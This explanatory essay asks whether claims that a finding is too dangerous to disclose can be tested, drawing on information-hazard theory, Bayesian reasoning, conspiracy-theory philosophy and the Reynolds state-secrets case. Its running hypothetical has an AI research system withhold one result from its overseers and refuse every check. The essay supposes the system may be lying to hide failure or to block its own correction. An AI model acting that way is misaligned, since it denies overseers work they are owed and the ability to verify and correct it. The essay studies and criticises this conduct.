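# Are claims that a finding is too dangerous to disclose unfalsifiable?

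## What it means to say a finding is too dangerous to share

A hazard claim is a statement that a finding exists and must stay secret because sharing it would cause grave harm. Governments make such claims about intelligence files, and security researchers make them about unpatched software flaws. The claimant is the person, institution or AI system that makes the claim. The overseer is whoever must decide whether to believe it and let the finding stay secret. The best evidence for the claim is usually the finding itself, so the claimant can refuse every request for evidence by repeating that sharing it would be too dangerous. Critics then tend to call the claim unfalsifiable, meaning that no observation could contradict it. Whether it is unfalsifiable depends on exactly what the claimant has said.

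Suppose a company has an AI research system work on open problems in some field. After several weeks, the system has 412 results and delivers 411 of them with full working. It writes only one sentence about the last, saying that the result is correct and too dangerous for anyone to see, including the company's own staff. The person overseeing the system doesn't know what the result is about. They can accept the claim, or press for more and risk exposing something that should have stayed hidden.

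### Information hazards

The risk posed by such a finding is usually called an information hazard, a term from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. *Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) defines it as a risk that arises when true information spreads, or might spread, and either does harm itself or enables someone to do harm. Bostrom leaves aside the harm that false information does, so a mistaken result is not an information hazard in his sense, however alarming it looks. He also leaves aside how serious these hazards are and how they compare with the benefits of knowledge, so a finding can be an information hazard and still be worth publishing.

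Bostrom sorts information hazards by what is passed on, and a few of his types matter for hazard claims. A data hazard lies in specific detail, such as the blueprint of a thermonuclear weapon or the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. An idea hazard lies in a general idea, even without such detail. A well-prepared developer may need only the general idea of using a fission reaction to make a bomb, and sometimes showing that something is possible is enough to set others to work on it. An attention hazard can arise even when the idea and the data are already public, because someone who wants to do harm has many options to search through, and pointing out the most potent ones shortens the search.

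How much the system could safely tell the company about the missing result depends on the kind of hazard. If it is a data hazard, the system could describe the result in general terms and withhold the numbers. If it is an idea hazard, even a one-line summary might reveal too much. If the danger lies in drawing attention, naming the field or even saying that something is missing could do damage. Bostrom observes that an adversary who notices an attempt at concealment may infer that the hidden idea is valuable. As an example of suppression that backfired, he cites *Spycatcher*, by his account a rather dull book, which became a bestseller in the 1980s after Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it.

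### Three statements in one

The system's sentence about result 412 combines three claims that can be false independently. The existence claim is that the finding exists and is correct. The danger claim is that someone who had the finding could cause grave harm with it. The withholding claim is that sharing it with a given audience would do more harm than good.

Software gives simple examples. Say a researcher announces a method for breaking the encryption that banks use, and the method contains a slip in the algebra. The existence part is false. The rest of the claim was reasonable as far as it went, since a working method would be dangerous and keeping it quiet would be wise. (Strictly, that holds only of the method as the researcher described it. Nobody can rob a bank with one that doesn't work.)

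Suppose the flaw is real, but the program ran only on machines their owners scrapped years ago. The finding is correct, but it isn't dangerous because no attacker can use it. The claim that it should be withheld is usually wrong too, although the write-up might include customers' names, which is a fair reason to keep it private but is unrelated to grave harm.

The final case is a real and serious flaw that criminals have been discussing on open forums for months. The existence and danger parts of the claim hold, but secrecy now protects hardly anyone and leaves the people who run the affected machines without a warning. It may still protect some people, because a fresh announcement can create an attention hazard by drawing in attackers who had missed the discussion. The withholding part is false only if the warning does more good than the extra attention does harm.

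Evidence for one part may therefore be very weak evidence for another. If the company checks the 411 delivered results and finds them sound, it has reason to think the last one is sound too. But it has learned much less about whether the system can judge danger, because none of the 411 required that judgment.

Whether a finding should be withheld also depends on the audience. The strongest claim is that it is too dangerous for anyone to see, which has to be true both for the general public and for a single reviewer in a locked room with no network connection. An overseer can consistently accept that the finding is too dangerous for the public but not for the reviewer.

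### What a test could show

A statement is verifiable if some possible observation would show it to be true, and falsifiable if it could conflict with some possible observation. A statement can be easy to verify but hard to falsify, or the reverse. "There is a mouse in this house" can be verified by catching the mouse, but it is hard to falsify without taking up the floorboards, because a mouse could go unnoticed for a week. "No mouse ever gets into this house" is refuted by a single mouse, but no number of nights without signs of one would prove it. The philosopher Karl Popper emphasized this asymmetry, and his analysis of statements that something exists is directly relevant to the existence part of a hazard claim.

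"Testable" is a looser and more practical word than "falsifiable". A statement is testable if someone can run a check whose result would make it more or less believable. Anyone with a trap can therefore test the claim about the mouse, even though an empty trap never refutes it outright.

Bayes' rule says how much more or less believable. In its odds form it reads:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

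The odds of a statement are the chance that it is true divided by the chance that it is false, so a one-in-five chance is odds of 1 to 4. Prior odds are the odds before an observation, and posterior odds are the odds after it. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the observation if the statement is true, divided by its probability if the statement is false.

Suppose a householder puts the odds that she has a mouse at 1 to 4. She leaves crumbs on the kitchen floor, and in the morning they are gone. A mouse would take them on 90% of nights. Without a mouse, her dog would eat them on 30% of nights. The likelihood ratio is 90 divided by 30, or 3, so the odds rise to 3 to 4, a probability of about 43%. The next night she sets a trap that would catch a mouse 80% of the time if there were one. It stays empty, which has a probability of 20% with a mouse and 100% without. The likelihood ratio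 is one fifth, so the odds fall to 3 to 20, a probability of about 13%. Neither observation settled the question, but each changed her estimate considerably.

If she had forgotten to set the trap, it would have been empty whether or not there was a mouse. The likelihood ratio would then be 1, and her odds would not change. Similarly, a claimant's refusal to show evidence should change an overseer's odds only to the extent that claimants with a real and dangerous finding refuse more or less often than claimants without one.

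### When the claimant is an AI system

People often rely on statements they cannot check. A patient who cannot judge a diagnosis can ask a second doctor, and usually has decent grounds for thinking the first is not lying. Either safeguard can help when the other is weak. An expert reviewer can catch a dishonest claimant, and when no reviewer understands the matter, the claimant's honesty may still be reason enough to believe the claim. When the claimant is an AI, reviewers may be less able to check the claim, and people may also have less reason to trust the claimant's honesty.

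Developers themselves expect a gap in ability between AI systems and the experts who would check their findings. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution*, which sets out the values and behaviour the company wants from its Claude models, describes the company's project as creating non-human entities whose capabilities may come to rival or exceed those of people. If result 412 rests on reasoning that no available expert can follow, showing it to an expert will not establish that it is correct. Judging whether the result is dangerous may be even harder, because the expert has to work out what a capable attacker could do with it, perhaps using a similar AI system.

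A separate worry is whether an AI system that calls a finding too dangerous to share is being honest. Anthropic concedes that training is far from perfect and that a given version of Claude could have harmful values or mistaken views. A system with mistaken views may sincerely warn about a result that is wrong or harmless, and AI systems do raise false alarms. One with harmful values may lie about the danger, for instance to hide that it failed at a problem or to withhold a result that would help people correct the system.

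An awkward case in between would arise if an AI system truthfully reported that a finding was hazardous, but the hazard was mainly to the system's own plans. Bostrom notes that what counts as an information hazard can depend on whose side one takes. When the police learn where a criminal is hiding, for example, that is a hazard from the criminal's point of view.

Anthropic wants honest models partly because, as AIs become more capable and influential, people will need to be able to trust what these systems say about themselves and the world. It gives this reason in a passage of its constitution quoted in *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework*, by the blogger thezvi. This is a good reason to train for honesty, but it gives the overseer no evidence that the training worked on the system that produced result 412.

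### Whether a model should say that it is holding back

Anthropic has published rules on part of this problem in its constitution for Claude, which say that Claude should admit when it is declining to share something. In a passage that thezvi quotes with approval in *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, Anthropic asks Claude to make clear any way in which its help falls short, and not to hand over weaker work while implying that it is the best it can do. Claude may keep its reasons to itself if it judges that prudent. Anthropic calls this being a "transparent conscientious objector".

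Under that rule, a system that delivered 411 results and kept quiet about the last would be in breach, but it would comply if it announced the last result and refused to say more about it. The rule therefore gives the overseer a claim to question but doesn't help them answer the question. It may also not apply to every research system, since Anthropic notes in the January 2026 edition of the constitution that some of its models for specialised uses do not fully fit the document. Under the constitution, Claude should also not undermine people's ability to oversee and correct it, even when it is confident in its own reasoning. Refusing to let the developer's own staff see a result comes close to doing that, at least if the result concerns how the system itself works.

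OpenAI's rules are more detailed and less uniform. The company's *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how its models should behave, forbids them from giving detailed, actionable steps for causing serious harm, and no developer or user can override the ban. In its sample answers to dangerous requests, the model openly refuses and often offers safer help. Where local law requires a model to leave out something that the Spec would otherwise allow, the model must tell the user in each response what type of information is missing and why, without revealing the content. An overseer would find the same disclosure useful for hazard claims, but OpenAI requires it only for legal omissions.

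Confidential instructions are treated differently, in that the model should generally neither confirm nor deny that they exist. In one of OpenAI's examples, a hidden instruction tells the model never to use a certain word, and a user asks whether the instructions mention it. The model should decline to answer, because "yes" would reveal the secret and "no" would be a lie. The October 2025 edition of the Spec does allow a lie as a last resort, when even a refusal would reveal something that higher-level instructions explicitly mark as confidential, or when a user is plainly acting in bad faith. OpenAI adds that some of its detailed policies on information hazards may themselves contain information hazards, which is a reason to keep them confidential. An outsider may therefore be unable to check a refusal against the rule behind it.

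OpenAI has revised these rules several times. According to its *Model Release Notes*, a September 2025 update changed the style of refusals to what the company calls safe completion, which it expected to make answers near a safety boundary more transparent. The August 2026 update added a section titled "Be clear about capabilities and limits".

It follows from Bostrom's point about concealment that a system that announces a gap also tells adversaries there is something to look for. Silence would avoid this, but it would also prevent an overseer from questioning the gap. The published rules don't guarantee that a system will mention a gap, since OpenAI states that its production models do not yet fully reflect the Spec, and Anthropic states that Claude's behaviour might not always match the constitution. A company that receives 411 results and no notice that one was withheld therefore cannot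 conclude from the rules alone that there were only 411.

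## Whether the logical form of the claim rules out a test

The claim that result 412 is too dangerous to see implies that the result exists, and that part of the claim is almost impossible to show false. This has little to do with danger or secrecy, because any bare statement that something exists has the same difficulty.

### Statements that something exists

Karl Popper set out the difficulty in *The Logic of Scientific Discovery*. No number of black ravens can refute the statement that a white raven exists somewhere, at some time, because no finite search covers all of space and time. In a later essay, Popper used the example of a claim that some series of Latin couplets makes the Devil appear if someone recites it in the right way at the right time and place. A lifetime of failed recitals wouldn't refute that claim, since there would always be other verses to try.

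The existence part of a hazard claim has the same form. No number of failed attempts to find a method would refute the claim "There is a correct method for breaking the encryption that banks use." The claim would be easy to verify, though, if the claimant handed over the method and let someone run it. Secrecy prevents that verification, but it isn't the reason searching can't refute the claim. Searching couldn't refute a chemist's claim to have a cure for the common cold either, even if the chemist were eager to share it. People seldom call the chemist's claim unfalsifiable, because they expect to see the cure.

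A claim that something exists can be refuted if it is limited to a place and time that someone can search. No search could rule out a mouse somewhere in the world, but an owner willing to take up the floorboards could rule out a mouse in one particular house. The system's claim is closer to the one about the house, because the system says that it has a correct result, not just that one exists somewhere in mathematics. If the company could read everything the system wrote and computed in those weeks, and found no such result, it would have refuted the claim. The obstacles are practical, since the system has warned against looking and the company may not be able to understand the records.

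### What specifics add

A claimant can also make the claim easier to refute by adding detail. Napolitano (2021), in *Conspiracy Theories and Evidential Self-Insulation*, compares two versions of the theory that the attacks of 11 September 2001 were an inside job. In the vague version, the attacks were part of a conspiracy by people trying to hide the truth. Nothing counts against it, since those people, whoever they are, could have planted any contrary evidence. In the specific version, government officials brought down the Twin Towers with nano-thermite, an incendiary they had hidden in the steel beams. This would have left residue on the site, but investigators did not find enough of it. Someone would also have had to carry an enormous quantity of thermite into the buildings unseen. The added detail makes the theory a better explanation if it is true, and gives critics something to check.

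The same is true of hazard claims. "I have found something dangerous" predicts almost nothing, but a company can test the claim "I have found a method that breaks this kind of encryption within a day, for less than $10,000 of computing" without seeing the method. It can encrypt a message with a new key and give the system a day and $10,000 of computing to read it. If the system can't, the claim as stated is false.

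A prediction with a date can also be tested. Suppose the system predicts that other researchers will reach the same result within two years. If they don't, the prediction is false, though we can tell only if someone would have recognised the result when it appeared. This forecast reveals less than a description of the method would. But the sooner others are likely to find the result, the less time secrecy gains, and the weaker the claimant's case for withholding it.

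An honest claimant may still have good reason to stay vague, so vagueness is poor evidence of bluffing. With an idea hazard, even the kind of encryption and the price of breaking it might reveal too much. But vagueness leaves the overseer with a claim that has very little content. Napolitano's complaint about the vague conspiracy theory applies here too, because there is hardly anything to support.

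The danger part is also, less obviously, a statement that something exists. It means that some person who had the finding could follow some series of steps to cause grave harm. If ten experts study the finding for a month and see no such steps, an eleventh still might, so their failure would not refute the claim. Carrying out the harm would verify it, but that is not an acceptable test. The claimant can make the claim easier to test by specifying who could do what, for instance that a chemistry graduate with $50,000 of equipment could make a lethal quantity of some compound in three months. Testers could then try the steps separately, with harmless substitutes, and a step that never works would refute that version of the claim. They would usually need the finding, or much of it, to do this, whereas the encryption test needed only the system's answer.

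The withholding part, in its strongest form, has the opposite logic. "Too dangerous for anyone to see" covers every possible audience, so it is refuted by a single exception, such as one reviewer who could read the result in a locked room and do more good than harm by reading it. The overseer could not be quite certain of having found the exception, because a reading that happened to do no harm might still have been a bad risk. The more modest claim that the public should not see the result is harder to refute, but it can be tested against ordinary evidence about whether criminals already have the finding and whether anyone has a remedy ready.

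### Why a failed test never settles the matter alone

Even a specific claim can survive a failed test. If the two years pass and nobody publishes the result, the system was wrong about something, but it can answer that the result is sound and that it overrated the other researchers. If the encrypted message stays unread, the system can blame a fault in the computers.

A hypothesis makes predictions only with the help of further assumptions about the instruments, the conditions or the other people involved. When a prediction fails, the hypothesis or at least one of the assumptions must be false, but logic doesn't show which to give up. Philosophers call this the Duhem-Quine problem, after the physicist Pierre Duhem and the philosopher W. V. Quine.

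*Bayesian Belief Protection* (Poth and Dolega, 2022) takes an example from the philosopher Michael Strevens. Uranus strayed from the orbit that Newton's theory of gravitation predicted. Astronomers could have rejected the theory, but they instead gave up the assumption that the solar system had seven planets, and so discovered Neptune. Changing an assumption to save a theory has also failed. As Gershman (2018) recounts, Michelson and Morley reported experiments in the late 19th century that seemed to contradict the theory that light travels through an invisible medium, the ether. FitzGerald and Lorentz tried to rescue the theory by supposing that the ether had certain electrical effects, but physicists later abandoned the ether.

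Strevens worked out how much confidence a hypothesis should lose in such cases, and Poth and Dolega apply his formula to conspiracy theories. Write *h* for the hypothesis and *a* for the assumption. If the failed prediction shows only that *h* and *a* are not both true, then

Pr(*h* after the failure) = Pr(*h*) × [1 − Pr(*a* given *h*)] ÷ [1 − Pr(*a* given *h*) × Pr(*h*)]

where Pr(*h*) is the probability of the hypothesis beforehand, and Pr(*a* given *h*) is the probability of the assumption if the hypothesis is true.

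In the example of the two years, *h* is that result 412 is correct, and *a* is that other researchers would find and publish such a result in that time if it were correct. If the overseer starts with a probability of 50% for *h* and 90% for *a*, and treats the two as independent, two years without a publication lower *h* to about 9% and *a* to about 82%. If the overseer instead had excellent grounds for trusting the system and started with 95% for *h*, then *h* falls only to about 66%, while *a* falls much further, from 90% to about 31%.

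So blaming an assumption can be the right response to a failed prediction, but on this formula each failure still lowers the probability of the hypothesis, unless the overseer was already certain of it or gave the assumption no chance of being true. Outside those two cases, an overseer who blames the assumption and leaves the hypothesis's probability unchanged has probably made a mistake in the calculation.

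Newton's defenders, the ether's defenders and the system can all protect a claim by changing an assumption. If "unfalsifiable in principle" means only that some such change is always possible, then every claim about the world is unfalsifiable in principle, including hazard claims and the 411 results that the company did receive. If a checker rejected one of those results, the system could say that the checker had made an error.

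### The dispute over self-sealing theories

Philosophers have argued about whether conspiracy theories have a worse version of this problem. Believers can say that the conspirators hid the evidence for the conspiracy and planted the evidence against it. Critics call such theories self-sealing, because missing or contrary evidence never seems to count against them.

Keeley (1999), in *Of Conspiracy Theories*, thought that critics were too quick to dismiss conspiracy theories as unfalsifiable. Unlike neutrinos, which are merely hard to detect, conspirators try to avoid detection, so someone who suspects a conspiracy has reason to expect missing evidence and false leads. Richard Nixon obstructed the investigation of Watergate, the scandal that followed a break-in at the Democratic Party's offices in 1972. Oliver North did the same in the Iran-Contra affair, in which officials got round a ban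 by Congress on funding Nicaraguan rebels. Investigators who insisted on falsifiability might have dropped both inquiries too early. Keeley thought falsifiability is a reasonable demand only when there is no reason to think that powerful people are steering the investigation away from the truth.

Keeley did object to how much distrust such a theory comes to require. One theory about the Oklahoma City bombing of 1995 begins with a few federal agents who knew of the plot, failed to stop it and covered up their failure. When the FBI investigates and reports no cover-up, believers have to conclude that the FBI is part of it. They have to conclude the same about reporters who looked into the story and published nothing. Each addition explains away evidence against the theory but makes the theory harder to believe, because more people have to be lying.

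Napolitano is stricter. She thinks belief in a conspiracy can justify ignoring some contrary evidence but never all of it. She calls such a belief self-insulated if the believer would use the conspiracy to dismiss any contrary evidence they could meet in normal circumstances (which exclude time travel and all-knowing oracles). She reserves the term "conspiracy theory" for self-insulated beliefs and argues that holding one is always irrational.

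Her argument uses the probability theory behind Bayes' rule. Evidence leaves a rational person's confidence unchanged only if the person is already certain or the evidence is irrelevant, with a likelihood ratio of 1. Nobody can rationally be certain that a secret plot exists. All possible evidence could be irrelevant only to a theory as vague as the one about unnamed people hiding the truth, and no evidence supports a theory that vague. A believer who starts with a more specific theory and rewrites it whenever a prediction fails isn't responding properly to the evidence.

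On Napolitano's account, the fault therefore lies with the believer, and two people can believe the same story in different ways. She imagines Anna, who thinks that vaccines cause autism and that drug companies are hiding it. If Anna already had independent reasons to distrust doctors and journalists, she may be rational in disregarding what they tell her. She lacks that justification if she began to distrust them only when they contradicted her, and then decided that the companies must have paid them off.

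Kurtis Hagen, another philosopher, replies that "self-sealing" has three meanings and that critics switch between them. It can mean that believers resist contrary evidence to some degree in practice, which scientists also do, often sensibly. It can mean that a theory could in principle survive any evidence, which is true of every theory because of the Duhem-Quine problem. Or it can mean that believers resist all contrary evidence in practice, however far-fetched a cover-up they have to suppose. Hagen agrees that the third kind of resistance is irrational, but he sees little evidence that it is typical. Napolitano relies mainly on the familiar experience of arguing with a conspiracy theorist, but people on both sides of most arguments find each other stubborn. Hagen also cites an experiment by Costello, Pennycook and Rand, in which short, evidence-based conversations with an AI reduced belief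 in conspiracy theories by about 20%, even among people with deeply entrenched beliefs.

Stephen Clarke, too, thinks any theory can be self-sealing, depending on the attitudes and behaviour of those who promote it. He also rejects generalism, the view that conspiracy theories should be dismissed as a class, according to Charles Sturt University's *When conspiracy theorists win; study examines conspiracy theories*. Particularism is the rival view that each theory should be judged on its own merits. Boudry (2022), in *Why We Should Be Suspicious of Conspiracy Theories*, describes particularism as dominant among philosophers, although he doesn't share it. Elsewhere he compares belief systems that absorb all criticism to black holes.

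The two camps disagree less than these labels suggest. Napolitano and Hagen both think that total resistance to evidence in practice is irrational, and neither thinks a story about a conspiracy is irrational merely because of its subject. Boudry and Napolitano (2023) point out that if "conspiracy theory" covers only theories with some further defect, such as self-insulation, one can dismiss the whole class without dismissing Watergate. Much of the disagreement is over how to define that term and how many believers have the defect. How many do is a question for psychologists, and the answer would not transfer to AI systems or security researchers.

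Poth and Dolega add a way to judge the cases in between, where a claimant gives some ground but keeps finding excuses. Following Strevens, they call the rescue of a hypothesis "glorious" if the hypothesis had earned more confidence than the assumption given up to save it. The discovery of Neptune is the standard case, and they count Watergate as another. Investigators gave up the assumption that Nixon's officials were telling the truth and supposed that there was a cover-up, which the Oval Office tapes later proved.

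A rescue is "desperate" if it gives up a well-supported assumption to save a badly supported hypothesis. One example involves the belief that Bill Gates planned the COVID-19 pandemic to implant microchips through vaccines. A photograph shows Gates receiving the vaccine, so the believer supposes that he bribed the nurses to inject salt water. This rescue is desperate because there is far better evidence that nurses are generally honest than that Gates planned the pandemic.

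Poth and Dolega concede that the difference between glorious and desperate rescues is one of degree, that it often becomes clear only in the long run, and that many glorious rescues in science may once have looked desperate. The distinction is therefore of limited use to an overseer who has to decide this week whether to leave a result sealed. The overseer can still compare how well supported the claim is with how well supported the discarded assumption was, and can count how many assumptions have been discarded.

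### When the claimant is the one hiding the evidence

Hagen's three meanings fit hazard claims without much alteration. A system that won't publish result 412, and argues that one failed test was badly designed, is resisting contrary evidence to some degree, though it may be right about the test. It could also think of an excuse for any other test, but that is uninteresting. The worrying case is a system that actually makes an excuse every time. It refuses a reviewer because reviewers might leak the result, blames the computers when it fails the encryption test, and says when the two years run out that other researchers must have found the result and hidden it for the same reason. By then the claim has grown in the way Keeley describes, and requires a whole profession to be keeping a secret.

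Unlike a conspiracy theorist, who says that somebody else is hiding the evidence, the person or system that makes a hazard claim is hiding it. Keeley's defence of unfalsifiable theories depends on the investigator being unable to get at the evidence, but the claimant already has it and could reveal it at any time, at least to one reviewer. In Watergate, the claimant would be in the position of Nixon, who had the tapes, and the overseer in that of the investigators. Keeley's argument then supports the overseer's suspicion, because the claimant's ability to steer the inquiry is a reason not to drop that suspicion merely for lack of proof.

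The difference also helps the claimant a little. Napolitano criticises believers who discredit a source only after it has contradicted them. A hazard claimant says at the outset that the evidence will be missing and why, so the refusal to publish is not an excuse invented after a failure. But a bluffer would say the same, so the refusal alone may not be evidence either way. It is stronger evidence of a bluff if the claimant agrees to a check and later gives a new reason for refusing it, since an honest claimant has less need to do this.

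Overseers can also make their own beliefs immune to evidence. Hagen notes that people can hold an official account as stubbornly as a conspiracy theory. An overseer convinced that the system is bluffing might treat a failed test as proof of the bluff and a passed test as proof that the system is cunning enough to cheat, so neither result would count against the belief.

It is useful to ask both parties, before the test, what they would accept as showing them wrong. One system might agree that if it can't read the encrypted message within a day, the overseer should treat its claim as false. Another might make the same claim about an identical result and accept no test. Since the first system has accepted a test that could show the claim is false, the claim can't be inherently unfalsifiable. The overseer can fairly say, though, that the second system is defending it in an unfalsifiable way.

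## How refusing evidence can protect a claim from every check

A system can end up refusing every test without announcing that it will. It can turn down requests one at a time, each for a respectable reason. Suppose the company's overseer starts asking about result 412.

### Five requests

The overseer first asks for the result itself. The system refuses, saying that anyone who had it could cause grave harm. This repeats the claim that the result is dangerous, and it is a good reason to refuse if the danger is real and the overseer has no safe way to keep the result. The overseer can still check the claim in other ways, because the system can show what the result does, for example by reading an encrypted message, or predict when other researchers will find it.

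The overseer asks for evidence of the danger, such as a description of who could use the result and what they could do with it. The system answers that the description would give the result away. That can be true of an idea hazard, but it is a poor reason if the hazard lies only in the data. Without a description, the overseer can't set the encryption test, because that requires knowing that the result breaks encryption. The overseer can't check the forecast either, because nobody could recognise the result if another researcher published it.

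The overseer then asks why a description would be dangerous, and the system replies that the explanation would itself be a hint. The U.S. Supreme Court has accepted similar reasoning. A witness may refuse to answer a question if the answer could help convict them, and the judge has to rule on the refusal without hearing the answer. The judge should accept the refusal if the setting suggests that an answer, or even "an explanation of why it cannot be answered", might reveal something harmful. In 1953 the Court adapted this approach to military secrets.

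But a judge in that position knows the question, the witness and the suspected crime, while the overseer knows only that the system was working on open problems in some field. The system could usually say whether the danger lies in the data, the idea or the attention that disclosure would attract. An adversary would learn very little from knowing which of the three it is, and the overseer could use the answer to judge the other refusals. If the system says the danger lies in the data, it had no good reason to withhold a general description.

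The overseer now offers a private reviewer, who would read the result in a locked room and report only whether the claim is right. The system objects that the reviewer might leak or sell the result. That is a fair objection to a particular reviewer or room, and a sincere claimant can say which arrangement would be acceptable. If the system rejects every possible arrangement, it is claiming that no person can be trusted with the result, a broad claim that needs its own evidence. Because the system already has the result, it is also asking the company to believe that it can be trusted with something too dangerous for everyone else.

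Finally, the overseer asks whether result 412 exists, and the system will neither confirm nor deny it. Governments give this answer when the existence of something is itself secret. As the constitutional specialist Louis Fisher recounts in *The State Secrets Privilege* (2007), people sued over secret eavesdropping by the National Security Agency after newspapers exposed it in 2005. The Justice Department told the court that its plea of secrecy neither confirmed nor denied the allegations, because either answer would expose state secrets.

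A refusal like that works only if the speaker gives it from the start and whether or not there is anything to hide. The system has already told the company about result 412, so it can't hide the result's existence from anyone who read that sentence. It can only withdraw its hazard claim, and then the overseer has no such claim to believe.

When the system refuses every private reviewer, the overseer loses the last check, since a reviewer could have read the result and found a serious error. If the overseer respects all the refusals, the company will see the same things whether the result is sound, mistaken or invented. The company can still study the system's track record on other warnings, but that is evidence about the system and would be the same if result 412 didn't exist. The company could also search the system's stored records, but the overseer has agreed not to look.

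### The gardener and the dragon

A well-known parable, which Antony Flew adapted from John Wisdom, describes a claim that loses content as it is questioned. Two explorers find a clearing in the jungle where flowers grow among weeds. One believes that a gardener tends it. They keep watch and see nobody, so he says that the gardener is invisible. They put up an electric fence and patrol with bloodhounds, but they hear no cry and the dogs never bark. He then says that the gardener also has no scent and feels no shocks. His companion asks how such a gardener differs from an imaginary one, or from no gardener at all.

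Carl Sagan told a similar story about a dragon in his garage. When a visitor sees only paint cans, Sagan says the dragon is invisible. Flour on the floor would show no footprints because the dragon floats, and a heat sensor would detect nothing because the dragon's fire is cold. Each reply removes a prediction, until the claim no longer predicts anything in particular.

The claim about result 412 has lost content in a similar way. The overseer might have expected something like "a method that breaks this kind of encryption in a day", and is left with something unspecified that could harm someone in some way. But the believer in the garden keeps changing what he says about the gardener, whereas the system's refusals mostly restrict who may see the result. The result may be ordinary mathematics that any competent reader could check if given access.

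### Defences built in and defences added later

The philosophers Maarten Boudry and Johan Braeckman distinguish two ways of shielding a belief from criticism. An immunizing strategy is an argument that someone brings in from outside to protect the belief, while an epistemic defense mechanism is built into the belief itself. On Popper's account, some of Marx's followers rewrote his theory to escape predictions that had failed, which was an immunizing strategy. Freud's theory had an epistemic defense mechanism because it already held that patients resist painful truths about themselves, so an analyst could treat a patient's disagreement as a sign that the analyst was right.

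The refusal to publish result 412 is also a defense mechanism, because it follows from the claim that the result is "too dangerous for anyone to see." That claim also implies that neither the company nor a reviewer should see it. If the system had said only that the public shouldn't see the result, turning away a reviewer would have been an immunizing strategy, because it would have needed a further argument about leaks. Refusing to say what kind of hazard the result poses would be an immunizing strategy under either version of the claim, since neither implies that refusal.

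Arguments added later to protect the claim deserve more suspicion than the defence built into it, because honest claimants and bluffers both rely on the built-in defence. But a bluffer who words the claim as broadly as possible from the start may never need to add any.

### Rivals that are sealed just as well

In *On Epistemic Black Holes*, Boudry and Hofhuis (2023) also argue that all beliefs about agents who deliberately evade detection, such as the plotters in an unfounded conspiracy theory, suffer from arbitrariness. If missing evidence is what one story would lead us to expect, it fits countless other stories equally well.

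The system says that sharing Result 412 would cause disaster, for reasons too dangerous to explain. Somebody else could say the same about withholding it. Refusing to explain would protect both claims from being checked. A rule of believing any hazard claim that nobody can check would therefore require the overseer to both share and withhold the result.

The refusals are equally likely under either claim (a likelihood ratio of 1), so the overseer needs something else to choose between them. If the overseer at first thought harm from sharing was ten times as likely as harm from withholding, it is still ten times as likely after five refusals.

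One difference is that the system actually made its claim, while nobody made the other. A statement from a reliable source is evidence, so this difference would settle the matter if the system had earned enough trust. It helps much less when the overseer doubts the system's honesty or judgment. The company could also run a second copy of the system, which might say the opposite.

The overseer can also use what people already know about the field to judge the claim. It's easy to see how publishing result 412 could lead to harm if it concerns the genome of a lethal virus, but if it concerns the side effects of a common drug, it's easier to see how withholding it could do harm. This works only if the system has at least named the field.

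Another reason to lean towards withholding is that the company can publish a secret later but can't take back something it has published. This is a good argument when waiting does little harm, but the effects of delay can also be hard to reverse. Persuading the designers of the C programming language to make it safer at the start could have prevented a great deal of insecure software. That advice became much harder to follow once so many programs depended on C.

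The best way to break the tie is to find a check that one claimant will accept and the other won't. If the system lets a reviewer read the result and the reviewer confirms the danger, the system's claim has support that its rival's lacks. The overseer then has a reason to prefer the system's claim, regardless of how frightening either story sounds.

### The crash at Waycross

In *United States v. Reynolds*, American courts faced a sequence of refusals much like the system's. On 6 October 1948, an engine of a B-29 bomber caught fire over Waycross, Georgia, during a flight to test secret electronic equipment. The plane crashed, killing six of its nine crew and three of the four civilian observers. The widows of the three civilians sued the government for negligence and asked for the Air Force's accident report and the statements of the three surviving crew members.

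According to Fisher, the government's early objections rested on hearsay rules and on a statute that lets departments look after their own records, not on military secrecy. After Judge William Kirkpatrick ruled in June 1950 that the documents were not privileged, the Secretary of the Air Force, Thomas Finletter, filed a formal claim of privilege. He wrote that the plane had been on a confidential mission with confidential equipment, and that it would be harmful to disclose "its mission or information concerning its operation or performance". The Air Force's chief lawyer swore that releasing the material would seriously hamper national security, flying safety and the development of secret equipment. He also offered to let the widows' lawyers question the three survivors about anything that wasn't classified.

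Kirkpatrick asked to read the documents to decide whether they held anything confidential. The government refused, and its lawyer told him that the decision belonged to the executive, not the courts. Kirkpatrick then treated the negligence as proved and awarded the widows $225,000 in total. The appeals court upheld his ruling in 1951. It warned that accepting such a broad privilege would be a small step from letting officials hide records "merely because they might prove embarrassing".

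The U.S. Supreme Court reversed that decision by six votes to three on 9 March 1953, without having seen the report. Chief Justice Vinson wrote that a claim of military secrecy must come from the head of the department, who must first consider the matter personally. A court must still decide whether the circumstances justify the claim, without forcing the secret to be disclosed. If there is a "reasonable danger" that the evidence would expose military matters, the judge should not insist on reading it, even in private. The more the other side needs the evidence, the harder the judge should press, but no need can overcome the privilege once the court is satisfied that military secrets are at stake.

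Vinson found a reasonable danger because the plane had been testing secret equipment, which an accident report might well mention. He doubted that the widows needed the report, since they hadn't taken up the offer to question the survivors. That was sensible, because the survivors might well have been able to explain the engine fire without mentioning the electronics. The case went back to the lower court, and the widows settled for $170,000, about three quarters of the original award.

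The ABA Journal's *March 9, 1953* (2015) dates the report's declassification to 1996. Judith Palya Loether, who was seven weeks old when her father died in the crash, found it through an internet search in 2000. She expected to read about state secrets but saw only a few references to secret equipment, which newspapers had mentioned the day after the crash. In Fisher's reading, the report contained clear evidence of negligence. The Air Force had not fitted heat shields to the engines, and nobody had briefed the civilians before the flight on using parachutes or getting out in an emergency. The report also showed that the government had falsely told the widows that it had prescribed no changes to the engines to prevent overheating.

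### Why the courts found no fraud

The surviving widow and the families of the other two went back to court, accusing the government of lying about the report. The case reached the Third Circuit, the appeals court that had once ruled for the widows. Aldisert (2005), in *Herring v. United States*, wrote for a unanimous panel that there had been no fraud on the court. To reopen a judgment after fifty years, the families had to prove by clear and convincing evidence that an officer of the court had intentionally deceived it. Because they were accusing officials of lying under oath, they also had to show that the sworn statements could not reasonably be read as true.

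The case then depended largely on what the word "its" referred to. The families took Finletter to be warning about disclosure of the secret equipment, which the report didn't describe, while the government took him to mean the aeroplane, which the report discussed at length. Aldisert found the government's reading more natural, since people speak of an aeroplane's mission and not of a radio's. The widows' own lawyers had read the sentence that way in their brief to the Supreme Court in the 1950s. On that reading, Finletter had claimed secrecy for the workings of the B-29, and the claim could be truthful even if the report revealed nothing about the electronics.

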